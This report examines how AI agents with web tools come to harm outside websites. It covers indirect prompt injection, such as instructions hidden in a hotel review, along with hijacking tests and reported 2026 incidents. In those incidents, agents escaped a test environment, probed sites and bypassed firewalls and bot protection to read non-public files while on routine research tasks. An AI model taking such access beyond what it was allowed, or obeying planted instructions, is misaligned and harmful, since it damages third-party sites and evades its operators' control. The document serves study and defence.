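# AI agents with web tools and the risk that they attack outside websites

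## What an agent with web tools can send, and to whom

An AI agent is a language model (a program trained to produce text) that runs in a loop. The model chooses an action, another program carries it out and returns the result, and the model chooses again. Chu (2026), in *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents*, adds that an agent keeps information from one turn to the next, plans towards a goal and uses its tools to change its surroundings. An agent's operator is the person or organisation that runs it and gives it tools and credentials. An agent with web tools can look up a timetable, fill in a form or buy a ticket, and each of these actions sends a message to a computer that usually belongs to someone else.

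Most of these messages are harmless, but some do harm, and the recipient may be a third party who owns the system and has not agreed to the agent's task or to any test. In July 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed just over a week apart that their models had broken into real organisations' systems during security tests (Fortune, 2026). How much harm an agent can do to an outside website depends on details such as which machine sends the request, what the request contains and whose key is sent with it.

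### From the model's text to the outside server

Suppose a travel company runs an agent that answers customers' questions and books their trips. The agent has three tools, which let it fetch any web page, call the company's booking system, and call an airline's interface (a web address built for programs rather than people) with a key the company has stored. A customer asks whether a hotel in Porto has parking.

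The company's program sends the question to the model, along with a description of each tool and the inputs it takes. The model cannot open the hotel's website itself, so it writes a tool call, a short piece of structured text that names the page-fetching tool and gives an address. The company's program uses that text to build a web request and sends it to the hotel's server, which returns a page. The program then adds the page to the conversation as a tool result and sends the whole conversation back to the model. If the page contains the answer, the model writes a reply to the customer. If the page only links to another page about parking, the model writes a second tool call and the process repeats.

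According to *How tool use works*, Anthropic's guide for developers, the model "never runs anything on its own". A program that people wrote always turns the model's text into web requests, and that program can refuse to send them. Some of Anthropic's tools, including one that fetches pages, run on Anthropic's own servers, where one request from the operator can set off several fetches before the operator's program gets anything back. An operator who uses such a tool can set limits beforehand but cannot inspect each request as it is sent. The source address, which is the network address the recipient sees, belongs to the machine that ran the tool, so in this case it is Anthropic's rather than the operator's.

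### The parts of a request

The agent sends the outside server an HTTP request, which has up to four parts. The address names the server and the page or function on it, and can include extra values after a question mark, such as search terms. The method is a single word for the kind of action. Headers are lines of information about the request, such as the software that sent it, the formats that software accepts and, often, a key or cookie that identifies the sender. The body holds content, such as the fields of a form, but many requests have no body.

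The tool's design determines how many of these parts the model controls. Anthropic's *Web fetch tool* gives the model little control. The model supplies only an address, which must already have appeared in the conversation, for instance in the user's message or in an earlier search result. This stops the model from making up addresses, but someone else may still have picked the destination, because a link on a page that the agent has just read also counts. A tool that runs commands on a computer lets the model write all four parts itself. The airline tool falls between these two. The company's program sets the server and adds the key as a header, while the model fills in a flight number and a passenger's name and doesn't need to see the key.

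A web address can carry data as well as identify a page, and that data can end up in logs. *The HTTP QUERY Method* (Reschke, Snell and Bishop, 2026) notes that servers and the systems that relay requests to them are more likely to log an address than the body of a request. Fortune (2026) reported in September that agents linked to OpenAI had requested one Vanderbilt University news address tens of thousands of times. Those requests wrote the agents' queries for FBI crime data, and one user's access key, into a log that anyone could read.

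### Why GET should only read, and sometimes does not

A request's method specifies what the sender wants the server to do. GET requests a copy of whatever is at the address. POST sends data for the server to process, such as a booking form or a forum message, while PUT replaces what is at the address and DELETE removes it. *HTTP Semantics* (Fielding, 2022), the current standard, classes GET as "safe", meaning the sender "does not request, and does not expect, any state change" on the server. Reasonable use of a safe method should also not put an unusual burden on the server.

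The convention lets search engines follow billions of links without the risk of doing something like cancelling somebody's order. Fielding adds that it lets software restrict its automated use of unsafe methods while handling content it has no grounds to trust. This second reason applies closely to agents, and an operator who lets an agent send only GET requests to unfamiliar sites is relying on it.

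But "safe" describes what the sender asks for, and the server may do something else. Some side effects are trivial, like a line in a log, but others are serious, because a programmer can tie any action to an address. Fielding's example is editing software that deletes a page when someone opens an address ending in "page?do=delete". The standard requires the site's owner to block such an action when the request is a GET, but not every owner does.

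The classic case is Google Web Accelerator, a program released in May 2005 that sped up browsing by fetching the pages behind links before the user clicked on them. Users of Backpack, an online organiser made by 37signals, reported that their pages were disappearing. The accelerator had been following the "delete this" links, according to *Google Web Accelerator* (2005), a post on 37signals' blog, Signal v. Noise. The accelerator also skipped the "are you sure?" boxes, which ran as scripts in the browser. eWeek reported complaints of deleted accounts as well.

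Many commenters blamed 37signals for breaking the convention that GET requests only retrieve data. Developers countered that the standard of the time specified only that GET "should not" do anything else. *Fighting RFCs with RFCs* (Willison, 2005) cited the companion document, which defines "should not" as equivalent to "not recommended". In the comments under the Signal v. Noise post, the programmer David Heinemeier Hansson added that crawlers had never been able to reach pages behind a login, so developers had felt free to be less strict there. The accelerator, however, ran in the user's own browser and could access whatever the user could see.

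An agent that works inside a logged-in session is in nearly the same position as the accelerator. Fielding excuses the sender from side effects that it did not request. That seems fair for a prefetcher, which cannot tell one link from another, but less so for an agent, because a language model can read the word "delete".

Reschke and colleagues introduced QUERY, the newest method on the list, as a standard in June 2026. It is safe, like GET, but carries its search terms in the body, like POST. A rule that treats every request with a body as a write will therefore block some harmless searches, and a monitor that records only addresses will miss what a QUERY request contained.

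### What the travel company's agent can reach

The entries below use these terms to describe what each of the three tools can send, assuming that the company runs all of them itself.

| Tool | Destinations | Methods | Credentials | Source address | Possible volume |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Page fetcher | Any public website | GET | None | The company's cloud server | Whatever the loop produces, until the company sets a limit |
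| Booking system | One internal server | GET, POST, DELETE | A staff account made for the agent | The company's internal network | Whatever the booking system can take |
| Airline interface | One airline's server | GET, POST | The company's stored key | The company's cloud server | The airline's limit for that key |

The page fetcher is the tool that can reach any outside website, though it seems the most harmless because it has no credentials and uses a read-only method. An agent that makes one request every two seconds sends 18,000 over a ten-hour night, and fifty copies running in parallel would send 900,000. Suppliers do not necessarily limit the number of requests. Anthropic, for example, lets operators cap the fetches its tool makes but sets no cap by default.

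A mistake in the company's own booking system may also affect hotels if the system passes reservations on to them. The airline has agreed to serve the company's bookings, but not to have its interface searched for weaknesses, so it is as much a third party to requests that do this as the hotel in Porto.

Assessing each tool separately also understates the risk, because the agent carries information from one tool to another. Something it reads with the page fetcher can affect what it sends with the airline's key. According to Chu, a defining property of attacks on agents is that the harm comes from a combination of actions, each of which the agent had permission to take.

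### Confused deputies, old and new

Security specialists call a program a confused deputy when someone who lacks authority tricks it into using its own. The term comes from Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* (1988), which tells a "nearly true story" about Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Tymshare's customers could run a compiler, a program that turns source code into working software, and could name a file to receive its debugging output. To collect statistics on how people used the programming language, the company let the compiler write in the system directory that held both the statistics file and the billing records. One customer named the billing file to receive the debugging output. The customer didn't have permission to write there, but the compiler did, and it overwrote the billing records.

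Hardy concluded that the compiler had authority from both the customer and the company, but no way to specify which it was using for a given write. The code that wrote the debugging output was correct until Tymshare added the extra permission. Checking for forbidden file names would not have solved the problem, because the list of sensitive files kept growing and some writes to that directory were legitimate. Hardy's remedy was to replace the file name with a capability, a token that identifies a file and carries the permission to write to it.

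On the web, the deputy is often a browser, which attaches a site's cookies to every request it sends to that site, whatever prompted the request. A hostile page can therefore make a visitor's browser send an instruction to a bank where the visitor is logged in, and the bank receives it with a valid cookie. This attack is called cross-site request forgery. In server-side request forgery, the deputy is a server that fetches addresses that outsiders supply, perhaps to preview a link. An outsider gives it the address of a machine that only the server can reach, or of a stranger's site that the outsider would rather not contact directly. In 2019, an attack of this kind on the bank Capital One exposed a cloud access key and led to the theft of data on about 100 million people in the United States.

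An agent can be a deputy in the same way, but it does more of the attacker's work. In the browser attack, the attacker has to work out the exact request in advance and normally doesn't see the reply, so websites defend against it by putting a value in each form that the attacker can't guess. A server that fetches links only requests the address it is given. An agent given a goal in plain language can load the form (including the unguessable value), compose a request, read any error message and try something different.

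The comparison to a confused deputy has limits. On a site where the agent holds no credentials, the only authority it can give an attacker comes from its place on the network, which provides the operator's bandwidth and a source address that the site has no reason to block. The comparison also assumes that someone deceives the agent, and in some of the 2026 incidents nobody did.

### What an outside site can suffer

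The simplest harm is overload. Every request in a flood can be a proper GET, as in the Vanderbilt case, and some pages use far more of the server's resources than others. A commenter under the Signal v. Noise post made this point in 2005 about saved searches, which change nothing on the server but can take a lot of work to produce.

Unwanted writes are changes to a site that its owner did not want. Fortune reported that agents made close to 30 edits to a chemistry wiki built by a high school teacher, leaving links there to help one another with tasks. The travel agent could similarly reserve seats that nobody means to buy. Software around the model can also cause an unwanted write by accident. If the connection drops after a booking request, a program that automatically resends it may book the trip twice, so Fielding advises against automatic retries of POST unless repetition is known to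 be harmless.

Probing means sending requests to learn where a site is weak, for instance by trying addresses that no page links to or inputs that no form would produce. It may damage nothing, but the owner still has to treat it as the start of an attack, because they can seldom tell the sender's purpose from the site's logs. An agent's ability to adapt also matters most in probing, because the model can use each refusal to decide what to try next.

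An agent may also use credentials that it already holds or finds. If the travel company's agent misuses its stored airline key, the airline's records will show the company as the culprit. The agent may also find credentials that somebody left exposed on a page, in a file or in a log, like the key in the Vanderbilt log. Using one of these can turn an ordinary visit to a website into unauthorized access.

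The last harm is relaying, in which the agent passes traffic or messages through someone else's service. Fielding warns of an old version, in which a badly configured proxy (a server that forwards other machines' traffic) sends spam. The agents in Fortune's report exchanged more than 100 messages through public text-sharing sites. When an agent relays an attack, it harms both the relaying service and the target, and the target sees the relaying service's address.

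None of this requires a powerful tool. The travel company's page fetcher could do all of it with GET requests alone. It can flood a site, open a "delete" address, try odd addresses, put a key it has found in an address if the site accepts keys that way, and use a public page-fetching service to visit another site. Restricting an agent to GET makes several of these harms less likely but doesn't rule out any of them.

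### How an agent comes to do it

An agent can end up attacking a third party in four ways. The first is hijacking, in which an outsider gets the agent to pursue the outsider's task instead of its own. The outsider usually does this through indirect prompt injection, planting instructions in content the agent reads so that it follows them as if they came from its operator or user. For the travel agent, that content might be a hotel review. A hijacked agent is a confused deputy in Hardy's sense, and the outsider victimizes both the operator and the owner of the attacked site.

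The user may order the attack. A customer could tell the travel agent to bombard a rival's website, and someone with better tools could run a whole intrusion through an agent. Chu cites Anthropic's disclosure of the first espionage campaign orchestrated with AI, but otherwise leaves misuse by people to a separate literature. In such cases nobody has deceived the agent about whom it serves, though the user may well lie about the purpose. The user is the attacker and the agent is the instrument, which raises the familiar questions of how to catch and deter criminals and the newer question of whether the model will refuse.

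An agent may also attack a website to finish its task. According to Fortune, OpenAI's models used a previously unknown vulnerability to get out of an isolated test environment and then breached Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The agents that swapped messages on text-sharing sites were working on a routine question about cancer statistics in Iowa. Looking for planted instructions would not help in these cases, because the behavior comes from the agent's effort to finish its task.

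Finally, the agent may mistake the target. Anthropic searched 141,006 runs of its security tests and found three incidents in which a model had got into real organisations' systems during a capture-the-flag exercise, a game in which the player breaks into a practice system to retrieve a hidden piece of data. Anthropic later reported a fourth, found in a further search. IT Brief New Zealand reported that in the most serious of the first three, the exercise's invented company had the same name as a real website's domain, and the model moved into the real company's systems after struggling to reach the simulated ones. Whether such an attack is a mistake or a choice depends on what the model took the target to be, which the target's owner has no way of knowing. Anthropic at first managed to contact two of the three organisations affected in the first three incidents, and neither had noticed anything.

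## How an attacker turns an agent against someone else's site

Anyone who can put text where an agent will read it can try to hijack the agent, and can succeed without breaking into any system. Attackers used other people's software to deliver attacks long before language models existed, and the earliest version required only a web page with links.

### Crawlers that delivered attacks

A search engine's crawler reads a page, collects its links and later requests the address behind each one. For *Against the System*, an article in the hackers' magazine Phrack, Zalewski (2001) put up a short page whose links imitated attacks on a web server, with a harmless stand-in for the damaging part. Over the next few weeks, crawlers from AltaVista, Lycos and dozens of other services read the page and returned days later to request the links. Some skipped addresses that ran scripts, and some skipped links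 to unusual ports (the numbered channels on which a server listens), but most of the powerful crawlers had neither restriction.

Zalewski also sketched a worm that would spread without sending any attack itself. An infected machine would publish a list of 10,000 random addresses with an attack attached to each. If the crawlers that followed the list succeeded once in a thousand tries, they would infect ten more machines, whose own lists would lead to a hundred more. He thought the page's author was the obvious person to blame, but that investigators might never find them, because indexing took weeks and many crawlers kept no record of where they had found an address. The author might also be innocent, since a teaching page can list such links as examples with a warning, and crawlers would still follow them.

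In an interview four years later, carried by the Computer Crime Research Center, he guessed that many major crawlers had begun to reject addresses that looked clearly malicious or very strange. If so, the checks still let some attacks through. In November 2013 the security company Sucuri reported that Google's crawler had sent SQL injection attacks, which slip database commands into a value that a website expects to be ordinary data. According to Dark Reading (2013), the crawler had picked up the attack links while reading another site. *Google Bot activity abused doing SQL Injection Attacks* (Paganini, 2013) notes that this method would appeal to an attacker because no administrator wants to block a popular search engine. DShield's *Vulnerability Scans via Search Engines (Request for Logs)* records a similar probe from Microsoft's Bing crawler, identified by both its name and its source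 address.

Criminals used the trick again in 2018, according to F5's *Abusing Googlebot Services to Deliver Crypto Mining Malware*. A campaign called CroniX was installing cryptocurrency-mining software through a new flaw in Apache Struts, a toolkit for building web applications, and some of its requests came from genuine Google servers. The trick worked with this flaw because the whole attack fitted into a web address. F5's researchers reproduced the trick with two servers of their own and described its limits. The attacker could choose the address but not the request's method, headers, body or time of arrival, and never saw the reply. Google's crawler also limited its request rate, so nobody could use it to flood a site.

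In January 2025, ChatGPT's crawler had no limit on how many links it would request at once. AI Incident Database's *Report 4541* (2025) reproduces an advisory by the researcher Benjamin Flesch about an OpenAI interface that accepted a list of links. OpenAI's servers requested every link at once, including duplicates. One message with thousands of links to the same site would therefore set off thousands of requests, from several ranges of addresses in Microsoft's cloud. Flesch rated the defect's severity 8.6 out of 10. His demonstration used 50 links and his own server, and the advisory doesn't mention any attack on a real site. He tried to reach OpenAI and Microsoft through about ten channels and got either silence or replies he believed were written by AI. Qrator's *How ChatGPT accidentally became a DDoS weapon*, a company blog post, says that OpenAI disabled the interface in late January,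 after press coverage.

In all of these cases, the crawlers sent exactly what the attacker had written, without a language model making any decisions, and the attacker had to know beforehand which request would do the damage.

### From planted text to outgoing request

With an agent, the attacker can plant a goal instead of a finished request. For example, the attacker could post a hotel review containing instructions for AI agents, which the travel company's agent reads when a customer asks which hotels in Porto are quiet. Such indirect prompt injection needs no special access. *MUZZLE* (Syros, Kerschbaumer and colleagues, 2026) tested web agents against an attacker who had only an ordinary user's rights on each site. Replies and comments worked better than new posts, because on a busy forum newer posts buried the attacker's post before the agent came across it.

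The agent retrieves the review as part of its normal task. An attacker can hide instructions in the review from human readers, for example by making the text white on a white background. The company's program may give the model the page's full markup or only its plain text. Converting the page to plain text keeps the instructions but removes the styling that would show they were hidden, so they look to the model like any other sentence in the review.

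The model then receives the company's instructions, the customer's question and the review as one run of text. Labels mark where each part came from, but the model is only trained to follow them, and nothing in its design enforces them. CAISI's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* describes this as the latest form of an old security problem, in which a system doesn't clearly separate trusted instructions from untrusted data. Programmers can largely prevent SQL injection, another form of the problem, by sending the command and the data to the database separately, but a language model has no separate channel for data.

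If the model takes the planted text as an instruction, its plan changes. The attacker can present the new action as a step towards answering the customer's question, so the model need not abandon that question. Syros and colleagues used this approach to get an agent to type its user's name and password into a fake login page, although the same models hesitated when the planted text told them outright to hand over the password. A model may also take up the attacker's goal and then return to the user's task before doing anything irreversible, as OpenAI's GPT-4o often did.

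Finally the agent sends the request, and nothing about the request shows that a hotel review prompted it. Unlike a crawler, the agent can adapt to the reply, but the attacker still doesn't see the reply unless the planted instructions also get the agent to send it somewhere.

### What the attacker gains by it

Attacking the site directly would be simpler, so an attacker needs some reason to go through an agent. One reason is that the site may trust the agent's source address more than the attacker's own. F5 noted that many security products let Google's crawler through without inspecting what it sends, and that a site that automatically blocks attacking addresses may block Google and lose its place in search results. Sites that want to appear in AI answers may come to treat the agents of large AI companies similarly. Most sites have little reason to trust the travel company's cloud server,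 but the airline knows it as a customer's.

Access to credentials is a bigger gain for the attacker, and the crawlers did not provide it. The travel company's agent holds an airline key and a staff account, and a browser agent may be able to log in wherever its user can. A hijacked agent is a confused deputy that lets the attacker use permissions they would otherwise have to steal.

The attacker is also harder to identify, because the target's logs show the operator's address and the attacker can delete the review before anyone looks for it. Tracing the culprit may still be easier than it was with Zalewski's crawlers, because an operator who keeps the agent's whole conversation has an ordered record of the planted text, the page it came from and the request that followed.

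An attacker has less reason to use agents to send a large volume of requests. Text on a popular page can reach many agents with different operators, so the requests come from many addresses. But an agent that must write a tool call for each request is slow, and each call costs its operator money. The flood that Flesch described would have come from ordinary code, with no model involved. An agent with a command-line tool could write and run such code itself, which would make it far more useful for flooding a site than an agent that fetches one page at a time.

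In exchange, the attacker gives up control. They can't be sure when an agent will read the text, which tools it will have or whether the model will comply.

### How often hijacking works in tests

CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, published its measurements in January 2025. It used AgentDojo, a test framework from ETH Zurich that simulates an office workspace, a travel service, a bank and the chat service Slack. In each test, the agent comes across planted instructions for a harmful task while doing an ordinary one. The attack succeeds if the agent completes the harmful task. The agent ran on the October 2024 version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, then one of the most resistant models on AgentDojo.

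The strongest existing attack succeeded 11% of the time. CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute then wrote new attacks for this model, developing them on some of the office tasks and testing them on others. The strongest new attack succeeded 81% of the time, and the new attacks also worked in the other three settings. A low success rate may therefore mean only that nobody has yet tried hard to attack the model.

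Repetition helped the attacker too. When CAISI tried each attack 25 times, the average success rate across five harmful tasks rose from 57% to 80%. If each try had independently had a 57% chance of success, at least one of the 25 would almost certainly have worked. The 80% figure therefore suggests that some attacks kept failing however often CAISI repeated them.

The average also doesn't show which tasks succeeded. One of the five, which had a high success rate, was to make the agent download a program from an untrusted address and run it. This may be the most dangerous of the five for an outside website, because the program can then send anything from the operator's machine without the attacker having to persuade the model again. Another was to make the agent send a personalised phishing email to everyone the user was due to meet that day.

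These rates come from tests of a model that is now more than two years old. They are better evidence of how much a measured rate can change than of how often attackers can hijack today's agents.

Syros and colleagues built MUZZLE, a system that automates the attacker's work. It first runs an agent on an ordinary task and records which parts of each page the agent focuses on. It then writes instructions, plants them in the most promising place, runs the agent again and checks the result. If the attack fails, MUZZLE rewrites the instructions or moves them elsewhere. The researchers tested it in a sandbox with isolated copies of a code repository, a forum, a marketplace and a database tool. They tried eleven combinations of user task and attacker's goal, running each five times against an agent built on GPT-4o.

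The agent took up the attacker's goal in 43 of those 55 runs and completed it in 18. Each run could include several attempts, so these figures show what a persistent attacker can achieve, not the chance that a single planted comment works. One successful search took about 15 minutes. The attacker also had a local copy of the agent and could read its traffic with the model while preparing the attack, an advantage not every attacker would have.

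Whether the agent completed the attack depended on both the model and the program around it. On the forum, GPT-4.1 tried to delete the user's account in four runs and succeeded in all four, while GPT-4o tried in five and succeeded in one. On the code repository, the researchers compared two agent programs that both used GPT-4o. The program that split the work between a planner and a browser operator added an outsider to the project in four of five runs, while the program that used a single model for everything did so in two. The planner received only reports of whether each step had succeeded, so it couldn't detect that the browser operator was following the attacker's instructions.

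### What people plant on live websites

Unlike laboratory attackers, most people who plant instructions on real websites aren't trying to cause serious harm. In *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang (2026) searched about half of the October 2025 edition of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, for 3,963 phrases typical of injections. The search covered 1.2 billion addresses on 24.8 million hosts. After reviewers removed matches in tutorials, news reports and similar pages, 12,075 injections remained on 9,676 pages, or about eight pages in every million. Two search engines for internet-connected machines supplied another 3,312 injections, bringing the total to 15,387.

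The true number is higher. The search relied on known phrases, so it could miss disguised injections and many that aren't in English. Common Crawl also contains little content from behind logins, and a site can show the planted text to AI agents but not to the archive's crawler.

The researchers sorted the injections by purpose. Some had more than one, so the counts overlap.

| Purpose | Injections | Hosts | Typical effect sought |
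|---|---|---|---|
| Disrupting the AI system | 8,894 | 1,864 | Useless output, such as random numbers |
| Protecting content or personal data | 4,093 | 1,795 | No copying, reuse or training |
| Detecting AI visitors | 3,096 | 245 | A telltale word in a form or message |
| Unclear | 2,632 | 121 | A different task, for no evident reason |
| Improving someone's reputation | 1,521 | 139 | Praise, citations or a job recommendation |
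| Extracting secrets | 13 | 10 | Disclosure of the operator's instructions |

The list has no entry for attacking another website. Even the 157 injections that tried to run destructive commands, which the researchers counted as disruption, targeted the system that read the page. Much of the rest resembles a dispute between site owners and the companies that copy their content. Site operators planted 78% of the injections, often in response headers that human visitors don't see, while comments and other user posts accounted for 1.4%. About two thirds of the affected Common Crawl pages that had an Internet Archive copy from a year earlier already contained an injection then.

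Khodayari and colleagues tested 100 of the injections by asking 13 models to summarise the pages containing them, with each page supplied in four formats. The models followed the planted instruction in 81 of 5,200 runs, or 1.6%. Small models followed it in 8% of runs when they received plain text, while closed-source models such as GPT followed it in 0.6% of runs across all formats. The models complied least when they received the raw server response, partly because many of these inputs were too long for them to process. In six runs, a model pointed out the injection but still followed it.

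A rate of 0.6% could still be useful to an attacker whose page has many readers. If each reading were independent, 100 readings would give the attacker about a 45% chance of at least one success. However, the sample is mostly crude text by people with modest aims, and the models had no tools, so the rate is weak evidence of what a determined attacker could do to an agent.

Security companies have reported similar results. Google searched Common Crawl for known patterns and, according to SecurityWeek, found pranks, attempts to keep agents away, search-engine manipulation and helpful guidance, along with some malicious attacks. Khodayari and colleagues cite Google's finding that malicious attacks increased by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026.

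*Fooling AI Agents*, a March 2026 report by Unit 42, the research arm of the security company Palo Alto Networks, describes more serious attempts. One page contained 24 attempts to get an AI reviewer to approve a fraudulent advertisement. Other pages carried instructions to buy a subscription, delete a database or crash a computer. Unit 42 lists the crash instructions as "denial of service", which usually means flooding a website with traffic, but here the target is the computer that hosts the agent.

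### Turning a security tester on itself

Agents that look for security flaws are an attractive target because they visit suspicious servers on purpose and have tools for breaking in. Mayoral-Vilches and Rynning (2025), in *Cybersecurity AI*, attacked a framework that Mayoral-Vilches's own company, Alias Robotics, makes for building such agents. They set up a web server and sent an agent to examine it. The server first returned ordinary headers, then a page whose text presented a disguised command as evidence of a vulnerability. In less than 20 seconds, the agent reported that it had found a flaw, decoded the command and prepared to run it. The researchers stopped the command before it ran, but it would have let whoever controlled the server take over the tester's machine.

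The framework already labelled web content as data, but all 14 variants of the attack still got past its safeguards. In one variant, the agent sent the server a list of its own settings, including an access key. After the two researchers added four layers of defence, none of the attacks succeeded.

Ordinary caution does little to stop a security-testing agent from running a planted exploit, because the agent has instructions to find and exploit weaknesses, and the planted exploit looks like progress. A customer-service agent, by contrast, has no reason to run a command it finds on a web page.

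The harm in this experiment fell on the tester, but the command could just as well have attacked somebody else, because the server in effect determined what ran on a machine with network access and attack tools. A company that hires a tester with such an agent therefore can't assume that it will attack only the company's own systems, even if the agent's instructions name no others.

### Whether the whole chain has been seen

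Planted text can harm an outside website only if an attacker uses it to hijack an agent, the agent can reach the site, and the agent's requests do damage there. The evidence that attackers can hijack agents is strong. Different teams have hijacked different models and agent programs using only text that an ordinary user or website owner could supply. How often this works on the newest models is less certain, and it depends heavily on the attacker's effort.

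Which sites a hijacked agent can reach depends mainly on its tools. Syros and colleagues tested two attacks that crossed from one application to another. In two of five runs, a planted reply on the marketplace led the agent to open the database tool and delete a table of orders. In one of five runs, a comment in the code repository led it to log in to the forum and delete the user's account. The user's task didn't involve the forum. The applications didn't share login sessions, so the agent used stored credentials to log in.

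These results show that text planted on one site can lead an agent to do damage on another. They don't quite show an attack on a third party, because the account and the database belonged to the agent's own user, and the forum only processed what looked like a customer's request. Some of the single-site attacks come closer to that. The agent removed other sellers' listings from the marketplace in three runs out of five and posted a scam link on the forum in two. Both attacks harmed people outside the task, though on a site the agent was already using.

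In their survey of live pages, Khodayari and colleagues found a milder version of the same mechanism. On 41 pages, 598 injections served as traps that get an agent to contact an outside address or otherwise reveal itself. Site owners set these traps to identify bots, but an attacker could use a victim's address instead.

There is less evidence on whether a hijacked agent could exploit a flaw in the site it reaches. The attacks that crossed between applications relied on valid logins, and most of AgentDojo's harmful tasks involve misusing tools the agent already has. Two other findings suggest that it is possible. CroniX showed that when an exploit fits in a web address, software can deliver it just by requesting that address, so a page fetcher limited to GET requests would be enough. OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face with no outsider directing them. It is unclear whether a model capable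 of breaking into a site would do so on a stranger's instructions. GPT-4o often backed out of plainly destructive actions, but an attack on a website can consist of requests that each look harmless.

Attackers have carried out the whole chain with crawlers at least twice, in the attacks that Sucuri reported in 2013 and in the CroniX campaign. Neither Khodayari and colleagues nor Unit 42 documents a case in which planted text led a language-model agent to attack a third party's website. Unit 42 did not know of a confirmed success even for the advertising fraud, which requires much less of the agent.

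That silence is weaker evidence than it may seem. Both studies looked for planted text but could not follow what real agents did after reading it. An attacker could also show the text only to one particular agent, or put it in a private message. The owner of the target site would see unusual requests from a travel company's server and would probably conclude that the company was careless or had been hacked. Only the agent's operator is likely to have a record connecting the requests to the review, and only if it has kept the agent's conversations.

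## When an agent attacks a site during an ordinary task

In May and June 2026, agents that OpenAI was training or evaluating attacked public websites while trying to look up facts, such as how much a government spent on skin medicines. The tasks had nothing to do with security, and nobody has reported any planted instructions that could have prompted the attacks. OpenAI and the Australian government have disclosed some of what happened. Outsiders found much of the rest from traces the agents left in public logs.

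### Traces in a link scanner and a web archive

An agent that can't open a page with its own tools may get another website to open it. The free service urlquery.net opens any link a visitor submits, checks it for threats and publishes a report. Arquivo.pt, a Portuguese web archive, fetches and stores pages on request. Agents used both services this way, which left public records of the addresses they requested and when. Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, based two investigations on these records.

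In *Early rogue AI agent activity and attempts to hack found on urlquery.net*, Cable, Chiu and colleagues (2026) went through tens of thousands of scans and found three sites where agents had moved from fetching data to testing for weaknesses. At one, the University of New Mexico's digital library, the agents were trying to retrieve a photograph. At another, Data USA, a free service that republishes US government data, they were trying to retrieve education figures. IT Masters Mag reports in *OpenAI en la mira tras brecha en Gobierno de Australia* that the agents' own malformed queries about the University of Iowa caused the errors that preceded the probing at Data USA.

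The third site belonged to the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, a government agency with data on prescriptions. Its firewall blocked the agents' ordinary requests and their probes. The agents then fetched the file from a server that the institute uses to prepare pages before publication, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI agent hacking spree widens to Australia, targeting government website* (2026). The file was public, but the agents bypassed the site's bot protection to get it.

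A week later, *AI Agents Targeted U.S. and Canadian Government Websites* (Cable, Chiu and colleagues, 2026) added two more cases, this time mainly from the Portuguese archive. The table combines both investigations with probe counts from Mint's *OpenAI rogue agents targeted govt and varsity websites in US, Australia*.

| Site | Dates in 2026 | Known attack attempts | Result | Link to OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
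| University of New Mexico | 25–26 May | 7 | No sign of success | Not directly established |
| Data USA | 28 May | 12 | No sign of success | Tied to agents that OpenAI has confirmed as its own |
| Australian Institute of Health and Welfare | 20–21 June | A few | Blocked, but agents got a public file from another server | Tied to the same agents |
| US Department of Education | 17 June | At least 1, among more than 200,000 requests | No sign of success | Likely |
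| Library and Archives Canada | 28 May and 9 June | 13, among 899 requests | No sign of success | Not confidently established |

The Department of Education case shows most clearly what the agents were trying to do. Their queries match a question in DeepSearchQA, Google's published set of web research problems. The question asks which of four southern states had the most school counsellors relative to the number of students reported as victims of race-related harassment. In the 40 seconds before the attack, the agents entered a zero, a negative number, a blank and several other odd values in the state field. Cable and colleagues consider the purpose of these requests unclear. A programmer might send the same ones to see how an unfamiliar interface handles bad input. But the next request was a crude SQL injection, which has no such innocent use on someone else's website.

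The number of requests may have mattered more to the department than the one injection. The 200,000 requests averaged more than two a second over the day. The department later told Transluce and reporters that it had seen no effect on its services. Because the archive had relayed the requests, the department's logs presumably showed the archive's address, not OpenAI's.

The attribution to OpenAI is more certain for some sites than for others. For Data USA and the Australian institute, Cable and colleagues rely on targets, tactics and timing that match those of the agents in the German wiki case, which OpenAI has confirmed. For the Department of Education, more than 10,000 requests carried a tag beginning with "oai". Anyone could add such a tag, so it would be weak evidence by itself, but the requests also came in the same weeks and by the same route as other activity linked to OpenAI. The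 company was still investigating the case when Outlook India published *In America, OpenAI's "Rogue" AI Agents Are Now Showing Up*. Cable and colleagues say only that the Canadian requests, which sought divorce records from 1905 to 1911, resemble the others in method and timing.

### The Medicare statistics portal

The most serious known intrusion took place on 18 June, at a public website with figures on Australia's health spending. An internal OpenAI model was researching how much the government spent per person on medicines for skin conditions in Victoria, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI sends staggeringly casual email to Australian government*. In the Prime Minister of Australia's *Press conference* (2026), Anthony Albanese said that the model was repeatedly blocked, found a way around the blocks and read public and non-public files. It also wrote files to an internal server, according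 to Services Australia, the agency that runs the website. Investigators had found no sign that it had read personal information or gone further into the agency's network.

Albanese announced a taskforce and said the government would seek advice on whether anyone had committed an offence. The acting prime minister, Richard Marles, called the data "not particularly sensitive", according to National Herald's *Albanese raises concerns with OpenAI over Australian health data access*. The government has since closed the portal.

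The next day, *Doubts grow over claims OpenAI agent hacked Australian Medicare portal* (Martin, 2026) questioned whether the model had needed to hack anything. Archived code from the portal directed users of the statistics service to a guest entrance that required no password. The "internal" file names may have been in the same public code, and the files the model wrote may have been chart images, which the portal had produced on request since at least 2018. Ciaran Martin, a former head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, said it was unclear whether this was a hack in the normal sense.

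OpenAI's own notice to Services Australia makes that reading harder to accept. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026), which relays the Guardian's reporting, the company told the agency that its model had got the server to run commands submitted through the portal's public reporting page. Guest access would explain why the model needed no password, but not why the server ran a visitor's commands, which no owner of a statistics website means to allow. The chart images remain a possible explanation for the written files, because neither side had released the model's activity logs when Martin wrote. The evidence that the model read files without permission is therefore much stronger than the evidence that it changed anything important.

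In *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), OpenAI apologised and accepted that its models had accessed government websites in unauthorised ways. It also apologised for its response, having notified Services Australia almost three months after the intrusion. Smalley and Greig (2026), in *OpenAI apologizes for agents breaching Australian government websites without authorization*, name three other agencies: the state of Victoria's health department, the crime statistics bureau of New South Wales and the Institute of Health and Welfare. In the Victorian case, agents found an exposed access key and retrieved configuration details and aggregate survey results. OpenAI later added a fifth service, a database of past bushfires in New South Wales, where a model had used specially written queries to work out details of the database's structure.

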